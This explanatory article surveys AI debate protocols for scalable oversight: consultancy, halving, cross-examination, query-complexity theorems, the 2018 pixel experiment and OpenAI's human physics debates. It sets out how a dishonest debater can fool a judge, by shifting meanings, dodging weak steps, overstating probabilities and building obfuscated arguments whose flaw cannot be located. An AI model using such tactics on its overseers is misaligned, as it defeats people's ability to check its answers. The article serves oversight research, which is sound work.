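# Which debate protocols let human judges detect errors by AI models

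## What is a debate protocol, and what counts as catching an error?

A debate protocol is a procedure for checking an AI system's answers. Two AI systems argue against each other over an answer, and a judge reads the argument and decides which side is right. The judge is usually a person who could not settle the question alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do.

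A recent case illustrates the difficulty of catching errors. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Within a day it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Even so, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

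Suppose a mathematician from a neighbouring field has to accept or reject one of the manuscripts that lack a Lean version. She can probably follow any given line if she works at it, but the error may be a single wrong sign, and she doesn't have time to check every line. Expert review of a major result takes months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

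An assistant could help a judge catch an error by directing her attention to the faulty sub-claim, one of the smaller claims on which the whole result rests. Once she looks at it, she may see the mistake without further help. The assistant could also give her new information, such as a theorem from the specialist literature that contradicts the result. Most debate experiments allow both kinds of help at once, so when a judge catches an error, it is hard to say why.

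### The protocols and what their comparison isolates

In the simplest arrangement, the judge answers the question without help. Her accuracy is the direct-answer baseline, and a protocol that doesn't beat it hasn't improved her judgement. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses this baseline, with AI models in place of human judges. For questions about a text, it also includes a version in which the judge reads the whole text, which serves as a rough ceiling.

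In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and had the consultant defend the wrong answer exactly half of the time. The judge therefore starts with even odds, as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer. The even split also imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

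A critique is shorter than either. It is a single message that says what is wrong with an answer, or that nothing is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a form of debate that starts from a critique. A proposer gives an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the two then argue before a judge, which in this study is a weaker AI model. Amplification instead splits the question into smaller ones that assistants answer. For the manuscript, each assistant might report whether one lemma follows from the lemmas before it, and the mathematician would combine the reports. A decomposition is the list of sub-claims together with the rule for combining them.

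| Comparison | What differs | What a gain may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Debate against the direct-answer baseline | The judge reads two AI systems' arguments | Anything in the transcript: facts, reasoning, a pointer to the weak step |
| Debate against consultancy | There is an opponent | The opponent's objections, or simply the presence of someone who argues for the right answer |
| Debate against double consultancy | The speakers reply to each other | The exchange, since in both cases the judge hears two speakers |
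| Debate against its opening statements alone | There are later rounds | The rebuttals |
| Debate against a judge who has the full text | Debaters select what the judge sees | A shortfall shows what the selection cost |

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a version of double consultancy in which the judge sees the answers of two consultants who worked independently.

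Debate is most often compared with consultancy, and this comparison is perhaps the easiest to overinterpret. One side in a debate always argues for the correct answer, whereas a consultant argues for the wrong one half of the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the consultant instead argues for the answer it would itself give. Elasky and colleagues use this version as the baseline to which they add a critic. It is also closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a single model because a user typically reviews one model's answer.

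### Choices that recur in the design

Most experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend. They then know which side is lying, and can study dishonest argument even though current models mostly try to be right. But models trained to be truthful argue weakly for assigned falsehoods or drift towards their opponent's position. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side's general view of the topic. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater defends the answer the model would give by itself and the other must oppose it. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the critic may agree instead of opposing.

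Debaters can speak simultaneously, each seeing only the earlier rounds, or take turns. Speaking second is an advantage if nobody can answer the last speech. Michael and colleagues had debaters write their opening statements simultaneously and take turns after that. They also didn't show the judge either speech until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which debater was dishonest.

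**Length.** In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a debate lasts three rounds and a transcript holds at most 900 words. A consultant gets 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that the judge reads about the same amount either way. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop and charged her for delay. Her score is

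S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. At p = 80%, one more round pays only if it lifts p to about 83%. Without some such charge the debaters could go on quoting until the judge had read the entire text, and the experiment would no longer be about debate.

Khan and colleagues compare interactive debate, in which the judge may comment after each round, with static debate, in which the judge reads a finished transcript. Consultancy needs a questioner, so in static consultancy an AI model asked the questions and the human judge only read the transcript.

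The choice of what the judge lacks matters most for interpreting results. In a withheld-source setting, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions, and let the debaters show the judge verified quotations. This setup is useful because the right answer is known and almost anyone can serve as a judge, since nobody can guess the plot of an unread story. But each quotation shows the judge part of the missing text, so a gain over the direct-answer baseline could come entirely from the quotations rather than the debaters' arguments.

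The alternative is a judge who lacks expertise. Carro and colleagues gave human judges claims about ten scientific and technological developments that the general public hardly knows, such as mirror life, and there was no document to withhold. But the judge still lacks some information, since a debater who knows the field will tell her facts that are new to her. Elasky and colleagues come closer to removing this difference in information with code and logic puzzles, though they used AI models as judges. The judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer and only has to check one against the other.

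### What to count

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but a judge can score well on it without catching any errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A judge who accepts all 100 scores 80%. A judge who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 15 of the 80 right ones, scores 80% too.

| | Accepts everything | Rejects 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances (wrong answers accepted, of 20) | 20 | 5 |
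| False alarms (right answers rejected, of 80) | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

For this reason, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For the verdict "wrong", F1 combines the share of rejected answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected, and it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 for the verdict "right". A judge who never rejects an answer has an F1 of zero for "wrong", so their macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5.

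Whether a false acceptance or a false alarm is worse depends on how the judgment is used. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning will pass, whereas a false alarm only withholds a reward from a good answer. A mathematician checking proofs may weigh the two differently, because her false alarms waste her colleagues' time as well as her own.

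Many experiments cannot separate accepting a wrong answer from rejecting a right one, because the judge chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and every mistake does both. Chance accuracy in this setup is 50%, so a judge can't expect to score 80% without evaluating the answers. In consultancy, researchers can count separately how often judges believed a consultant who defended the wrong answer and how often they rejected one who defended the right answer.

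A judge may correctly reject an answer without finding the error in it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, observe that most studies check only whether the verdict was right, with far less attention to whether the judge found the actual flaw. A mathematician who rejects a manuscript because the introduction reads oddly may be right to reject it but still miss a sign error, and she will presumably accept the next faulty manuscript if it is better written. Testing whether judges find the flaw requires material in which experts have marked where each solution goes wrong, which Recchia and colleagues built their datasets to supply. Even a judge who examines the right place can fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways this can happen. The check itself may let a false claim through, or the person may carry it out incorrectly.

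A judge can report her confidence along with her verdict. She is calibrated if she is right 70% of the time when she reports 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels. The Brier score combines confidence and correctness. It is the average squared difference between the probability she gives her answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, so a judge who reports 90% confidence scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Khan and colleagues also measure accuracy after discarding verdicts below a given confidence level, which resembles the sensible practice of having an unsure judge pass the case to a specialist.

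Finally, researchers can ask the same judge for an answer before and after a debate. Carro and colleagues recorded each person's choice and a confidence from 0 to 100, showed the debate, and asked again. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, so that they could observe debate misleading people as well as correcting them. A rise from 50 to 60 right answers among 100 judges could mean ten corrections and no losses, or thirty corrections and twenty losses, so the net change alone doesn't show how many judges were misled. Some judges might also change their minds just from seeing the question again, so this method still needs a comparison group, which consultancy provided in their study.

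### Does accuracy measure the right thing?

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the purpose of a protocol is to give AI systems an incentive to be honest. Their counterexample is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose correctly, and in a small trial on school mathematics, one model did so more than 90% of the time. Judge accuracy under OpenTrust would therefore be high, even though the protocol provides no oversight and does not penalize a model for lying.

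They propose to measure the incentive directly. Let the system argue for the true answer, and write p₁ for the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In a separate run let it argue for the false answer, and write p₂ for the probability that the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₂.

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the measure is about 0.29, so telling the truth earns more. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from two different conversations. Under OpenTrust both equal 1, so the measure is correctly zero. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as "the system", so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the measure rises with the probability that the judge gives to the truth. The dispute over accuracy has little practical effect for such debates, but it matters for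 consultancy, where accuracy depends on how often one assumes the consultant will lie. The new measure doesn't require that assumption.

Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves roughly as a truly deceptive one would. They tested it on 100 school mathematics questions, using a single AI model as the judge and no human judges. Because the measure is an average, a protocol could also score well while failing to penalize a rare but serious lie.

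A positive agent score difference doesn't show that the judge catches errors. In the paper's example, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the system argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the system argues for that. If she accepts any answer she thinks more likely than not, she accepts both. The positive difference might still push a model towards honesty over many rounds of training, but the mathematician checking the manuscript would have approved the wrong sign.

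## How can a judge check a long argument by examining one step?

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which debater said the most useful true thing; that debater wins and the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one, unlike in most later experiments.

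"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. The judge doesn't end it herself, because she might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and sure of Alaska after the third.

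A full comparison of the two places would also cover beaches, the weather in February and whether Hawaii beats both. The debate follows only one line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii instead, Bob should have won, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The judge decides the one point that remains and infers the rest, on the assumption that Alice would have raised a better objection to Bali if there had been one. The reliability of this inference depends on how skilled the debaters are. An amateur who watches two professionals play Go makes a similar inference when she concludes from the final score that the winner is probably the stronger player, although she couldn't have evaluated any of the moves.

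A debater loses if one flaw is proven, however good their other arguments were. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still believe the moving one. The whole proposal also depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they think needs to be tested in each setting.

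### Halving the dispute

In the holiday example, the debaters have to find the decisive point themselves. For problems with more structure, the rules can force them towards it. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. In a small case, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob names a false one, and Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

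| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

After four splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks four small sums and notices that 15 is 3 × 5. If Alice had given the right total, every later number could also have been right, and Bob would have had no error to expose.

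For 16 numbers this is a waste of effort, but doubling the range adds only one split. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), a hundred splits are enough, and the judge still tests only one number. The same method works for any long calculation made of fixed steps. Alice states the result and the state of the calculation halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

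### What perfect play can decide

Irving and colleagues describe the power of the game in terms of PSPACE, a class of problems from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can decide, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question. For a question of n symbols, the memory may grow like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a cap on the number of moves. A computer could try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory, though it would never finish in practice.

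"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE (the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory), one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. This is possible because the debaters can repeatedly halve the part of the calculation they disagree about. A computer with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, so if it hasn't finished after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. With 1,000 bits of memory, a calculation could therefore take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than anyone could run, but 1,000 halvings narrow the dispute to one step, which the judge can check quickly.

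Shorter debates let a judge settle fewer kinds of problems. A judge who works alone can settle the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, the class P. If one system may show her supporting evidence, she can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, the class NP. If an opponent may then critique the answer once, she can settle problems one level above NP. Each further reply adds another level, and PSPACE requires a number of replies that grows with the length of the question. Complexity theorists believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

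A single untrusted system can convince a computer of the answer to any problem in PSPACE without an opponent, but the classic method first translates the judge's decision procedure into algebra, and nobody can do that with a person's judgement. Adding an opponent makes the translation unnecessary, because the judge only has to answer the final question. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that earlier single-system proofs fail when the calculation has to consult human judgement, and develops new ones for calculations that are robust to some errors.

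Irving and colleagues present all this as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. If the analogy holds, the game is limited by the debaters' ability and how well developers can train them, rather than by the judge's time.

### The pixel experiment

The measured results in the 2018 paper come from an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier, not a human. The researchers trained this small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels picked at random from the inked part of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

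In the debate version, two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the same classifier. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The debaters were search programs that tested thousands of continuations on the classifier before each move.

| What the classifier saw | Six pixels | Four pixels |
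|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar free to change the claim | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar names one false digit in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |

The debate figures give the share of images on which the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first. The middle row is a better measure of the effect of choosing the pixels than the comparison of the top and bottom rows in the paper's abstract. In the middle row, the classifier still chose among all ten digits and saw the same number of pixels as in the top row. With six pixels, its accuracy was 15 points higher, although the liar had picked half of them.

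The rest of the gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit. The honest debater could then look for pixels that ruled out that digit and ignore the other eight. The experiment tried all nine false digits and counted the image as a loss if any of them succeeded, so the gain didn't come from the liar having to guess which one would work. Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. It raised the honest debater's win rate in six-pixel games from 81.5% to 90.4% when moving second, and from 67.4% to 87.4% when moving first.

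So for this classifier, better selection helped even with the number of pixels held fixed. But selection may not have been the only cause of the judge's accuracy, because the judge couldn't see the image and every pixel gave it new information. The setting also favoured the debaters, who could test each move on the judge in advance. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which left the honest debater no way to show the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

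Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel per debate. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it's a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the dispute narrows until a single pixel decides it. Often nobody needs to reveal anything. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel to disprove it, he has in effect admitted that she's right. Irving's team reports that lying was extremely difficult in informal play, but they left a proper test with people to later work. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the next step again involved a classifier, which Kovařík trained through debate.

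### Cross-examination

Halving takes one round per split. Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020, gets to the disputed step at once. One debater writes out the entire calculation, and the other names a single step as wrong. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use cross-examination to work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. The transcript itself can be any length.

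They treat the calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one by a fixed rule. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. A computer's calculation on a question of fixed length can always take this form. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice claims that the answer is 0 and writes down the value of every gate.
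2. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from the values of its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up its value and those of its inputs, and applies the rule for that gate.

If the true answer is 1, Bob can always find a flaw to name. Alice can't safely misstate the bits of the question, because the judge can look them up. If every gate followed from its inputs, the last gate's value would be 1, which contradicts the claim that the answer is 0, and Bob would point to that gate. If Alice writes 0 there, at least one gate must break its rule. It may be the only one, with every later gate worked out correctly, just as every line after a sign error can follow from the line before. A false accusation doesn't help Bob, because the judge will see that the gate is right.

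Take a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or 1,048,576. Each bit of Bob's message halves the number of gates he could mean, so 20 bits identify one gate. Suppose it's an AND gate. The judge reads three more bits and finds that both inputs are 1, but that Alice wrote 0 for the gate. Alice loses, and the judge has read 23 bits. In general,

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

Of the 23 bits, 20 identify the gate and 3 give the values there. Without the 20, a judge picking a gate at random would have about one chance in a million of finding a single wrong one. Checking every gate, at a minute each, would take her two years without sleep. She learns no new facts about the subject from Bob, since she already knew the rule for an AND gate and could look up Alice's values from the start. In this model, the judge catches the error because Bob chose the right sub-claim.

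Bits are a poor measure of human effort, though. A mathematician reads "page 412, line 7" in a second and may then spend an afternoon checking that line. The formula limits how many places she has to check, but a step in a real argument can be much harder to judge than an AND gate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a version in which the debaters descend through the circuit one gate at a time. Alice says the final AND gate outputs 0, so she must point to one of its inputs that is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob, who says the OR gate outputs 1, must point to one of its inputs that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge looks up. She reads one bit per level and one at the end. For a million gates in a balanced tree 20 levels deep, she reads 21 bits, slightly fewer than the 23 that cross-examination needs. If a circuit with the same number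 of gates is 1,000 levels deep, she reads 1,001 bits, while cross-examination still needs 23.

A judge can sometimes catch an error without an opponent who names the faulty step. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) describes a judge with a small, fixed memory who checks a calculation by a machine that reads the question with several heads at once. One debater reports what every head reads at each step. The judge secretly picks one head at random and checks only the reports about that head. The opponent still chooses some of the machine's moves and ends a run in which the judge has missed a lie. With six heads, the judge has at least a 1/12 chance of catching a liar in each run, so 53 runs reduce the chance of missing the lie to below 1%. This works because a false report must concern one of only six heads. It wouldn't work for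 one bad gate among a million, and Gezer's result covers only problems in P.

### How the reading grows with the question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the problems with a debate query complexity of O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n for a question of n bits. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the computer consult a note of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

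The proof that so few bits suffice starts from the 2018 game, in which the judge needs polynomial time to assess the transcript. Her procedure can therefore be written as a circuit. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, which gives every step that a judge who read the whole transcript would have taken. Bob names one gate and the real judge checks it. If the circuit has n³ gates, she reads 3 log₂ n + 3 bits.

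The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at a polynomial number of places. The debaters can skip the rounds she never consults, and the note can be a table of polynomial length that lists what she does in every case.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a question of one million bits. They say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but their own formula gives a number that rises with the size of the circuit. If n is the number of bits in the question, the judge needs about 23 bits for a circuit of n gates, 43 for n² gates and 63 for n³ gates. Even 63 is tiny compared with a million, and doubling the length of the question adds only three bits for a circuit of n³ gates.

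The judge can't do much better than this. Suppose she reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones she has already read. Across all possible values of those bits, there are fewer than 2ˡ places she could look. If the answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, those places must include all n, or she would give the same verdict on two questions with different answers. She therefore needs to read more than log₂ n bits, which means at least 20 for a million-bit question. Even if she chooses at random what to read and may be wrong a third of the time, she still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 in this example.

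Nobody knows whether any problem in P needs appreciably more bits. A proof that one of them requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that no circuit with fewer than 8n gates can solve it. The best bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, so such a proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

### What the theorems assume

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several debate protocols, including cross-examination, and describes each as insufficient in some way. Much of the difficulty comes from three assumptions behind the theorems.

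One assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the halving game, Bob has to know the true state of the calculation at the midpoint to say which half is false. No real system can know this if the calculation takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) think this makes the original framework less useful, and they design protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps. Cross-examination has a similar problem, since Bob must find the one bad gate. If he can't, because Alice has produced an obfuscated argument, the 23 bits don't help the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether the logarithmic bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* also questions whether the two systems will be equally able and whether one of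 them will be truthful.

The theorems also assume that the judge makes no mistake on the step she sees. If she believes that 15 is prime, Alice wins with a false count, and nothing earlier in the debate corrects the judge's mistake. The 2018 theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a human judge brings whatever abilities she has. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that all earlier theory treats human judgement as a black box that returns an answer to any question. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explores the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but warns that debaters might steer the judge towards those questions.

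Finally, the judge must be able to check a step in isolation. Whether a gate is right depends only on its two inputs, not on the other million gates. Irving and colleagues try to extend this to a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. In their example, Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. After some exchanges, the dispute narrows to whether "free functors are unique" follows from three statements about functors and adjoints that both debaters accept. The judge may be able to see that it follows without knowing what a functor is. Alice can't then dispute one of the three statements, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this. A debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't, and a judge who understands only three statements at a time may lose track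 of a debate with a hundred.

A judge can catch a sign error in a proof by examining the line that contains it, but some errors are visible only across many steps. Suppose Alice describes a process that involves chance, and in her account a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Each toss is plausible, and only the whole sequence shows that something is wrong. Irving and colleagues concede that halving fails for such processes, because a liar can choose random events that pass inspection one at a time but are wildly improbable together. Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence raise a related problem. The researchers suggest that debaters should state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can challenge any overstatement, but they think experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such debates.

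## What if the honest debater cannot find the faulty step?

A judge can settle a long argument by checking a single step, but only if the honest debater can tell her which step to check. In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates in which people played the AI systems, looking for rules that would let a non-expert judge rely on competing experts. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how the dishonest debaters kept avoiding being caught and how the team changed the rules in response. By the end of 2020, the researchers had an answer to most of the tricks, but not to wrong arguments whose faulty step neither debater could find.

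### Debates about physics puzzles

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because the melted ice weighs as much as the water the cube pushed aside. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

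At first the debaters wrote free-form messages of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines, one with no help and one with a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. But the workers hurried through the task. Better judges who could question the debaters didn't solve the problem, even when they were very smart and spent about an hour on a debate. The researchers then dropped the statistical comparison and looked for what made debates fail, mostly by debating among themselves. This gave them a list of tricks that worked, but no estimate of how often an ordinary judge would fall for them.

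The simplest trick was to avoid the weak part of the argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if some parts of the ice were denser than others. The dishonest side asked what that meant and responded with a new question. A dishonest debater who got to set up the problem could even lead the judge to the wrong answer using only true claims, by dividing the problem up incorrectly.

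The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, then object to each other's claims. A debater who receives an objection either concedes or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge eventually decides the whole debate on the last, narrow point. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

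In 250 characters nobody can explain exactly what they mean, and dishonest debaters profited from this. Suppose an iceberg with a large pocket of air floats in a full tub. Alice, who is dishonest, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. Her conclusion is false, but "the iceberg" has two meanings:

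| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes, the ice sinks into space that the air had filled | No |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

Alice's argument requires both that the displacement increases and that this increase would make the tub overflow. If Bob denies the first claim, she replies that she meant only the ice. If he denies the second, she replies that she meant the ice and the air. Bob can try to explain to the judge that she switched meanings, but in practice this didn't work reliably.

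Letting Bob question an earlier copy of Alice, saved at the moment she made the statement, seemed to help. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack. If it answers "only the ice", he attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers "the ice and the air", he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If several copies disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. Like a fully written-out calculation, cross-examination commits Alice to every detail in advance. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed a substitute for human debaters. If Alice's answer surprises Bob, the two go back to the point where she made the statement, settle what she meant, and continue from there.

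Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list further tricks and the rules they added against them.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Make true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters may also dispute which answer the claims support |
| Return to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of their score |
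| Overstate probabilities slightly | The score rewards accurate probabilities, not the number of wins |
| Exploit an opponent who knows only that two claims can't both be true | Debaters judge each later claim on the assumption that the earlier ones hold |

Debates need the rule about probabilities because small exaggerations usually help a debater. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look more accurate than one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100.

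The researchers also screened the online workers who served as judges, accepting only those who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges were therefore attentive but still found the physics hard.

### Arguments with no findable flaw

None of these rules helped with a problem that Beth Barnes ran into while playing both sides of a debate about two water pipes. She believed that, without friction, water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. She used it to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which would make the water squirt farther from it. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong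 but couldn't say where. She could still present the perpetual motion argument, but then the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument obfuscated. It contains an error that ruins it, and both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can locate the error. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Alice claims it is prime. She picks a number X and says RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. A quick test proves factors exist, so Bob knows at least one of her statements is false. But the test doesn't find the factors, and Bob can't reliably say which statement is false without finding them, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

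Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since Bob might convince her that factors are much harder to find than a mistake in his own proof. They worry about obfuscated arguments that look like honest ones. A liar can build these to any size using a method from formal logic. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She chooses a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true, then claims both A and "A implies F". Together these claims would prove F, so one of them must be false, but Bob doesn't know which.

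He asks her to justify both. She chooses two more statements of the same kind, B and C. To support A, she claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". To support "A implies F", she does the same with C. Exactly one of the four new claims is false:

| If in fact | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
| A is false and B is false | If B implies A, then A |
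| A is true and C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true and C is false | If C implies (A implies F), then (A implies F) |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob has a one in four chance of naming the false claim. Each further round doubles the number of claims, and still only one of them is false, even when there are 1,024 after ten rounds.

In a physics debate, Alice would use ordinary claims instead of logical symbols. She would look for a claim that is probably true if her answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest expert would say. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, one of the researchers said they hadn't tested this systematically. The main evidence that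 equally able opponents can't find the flaws is therefore the team's own attempts.

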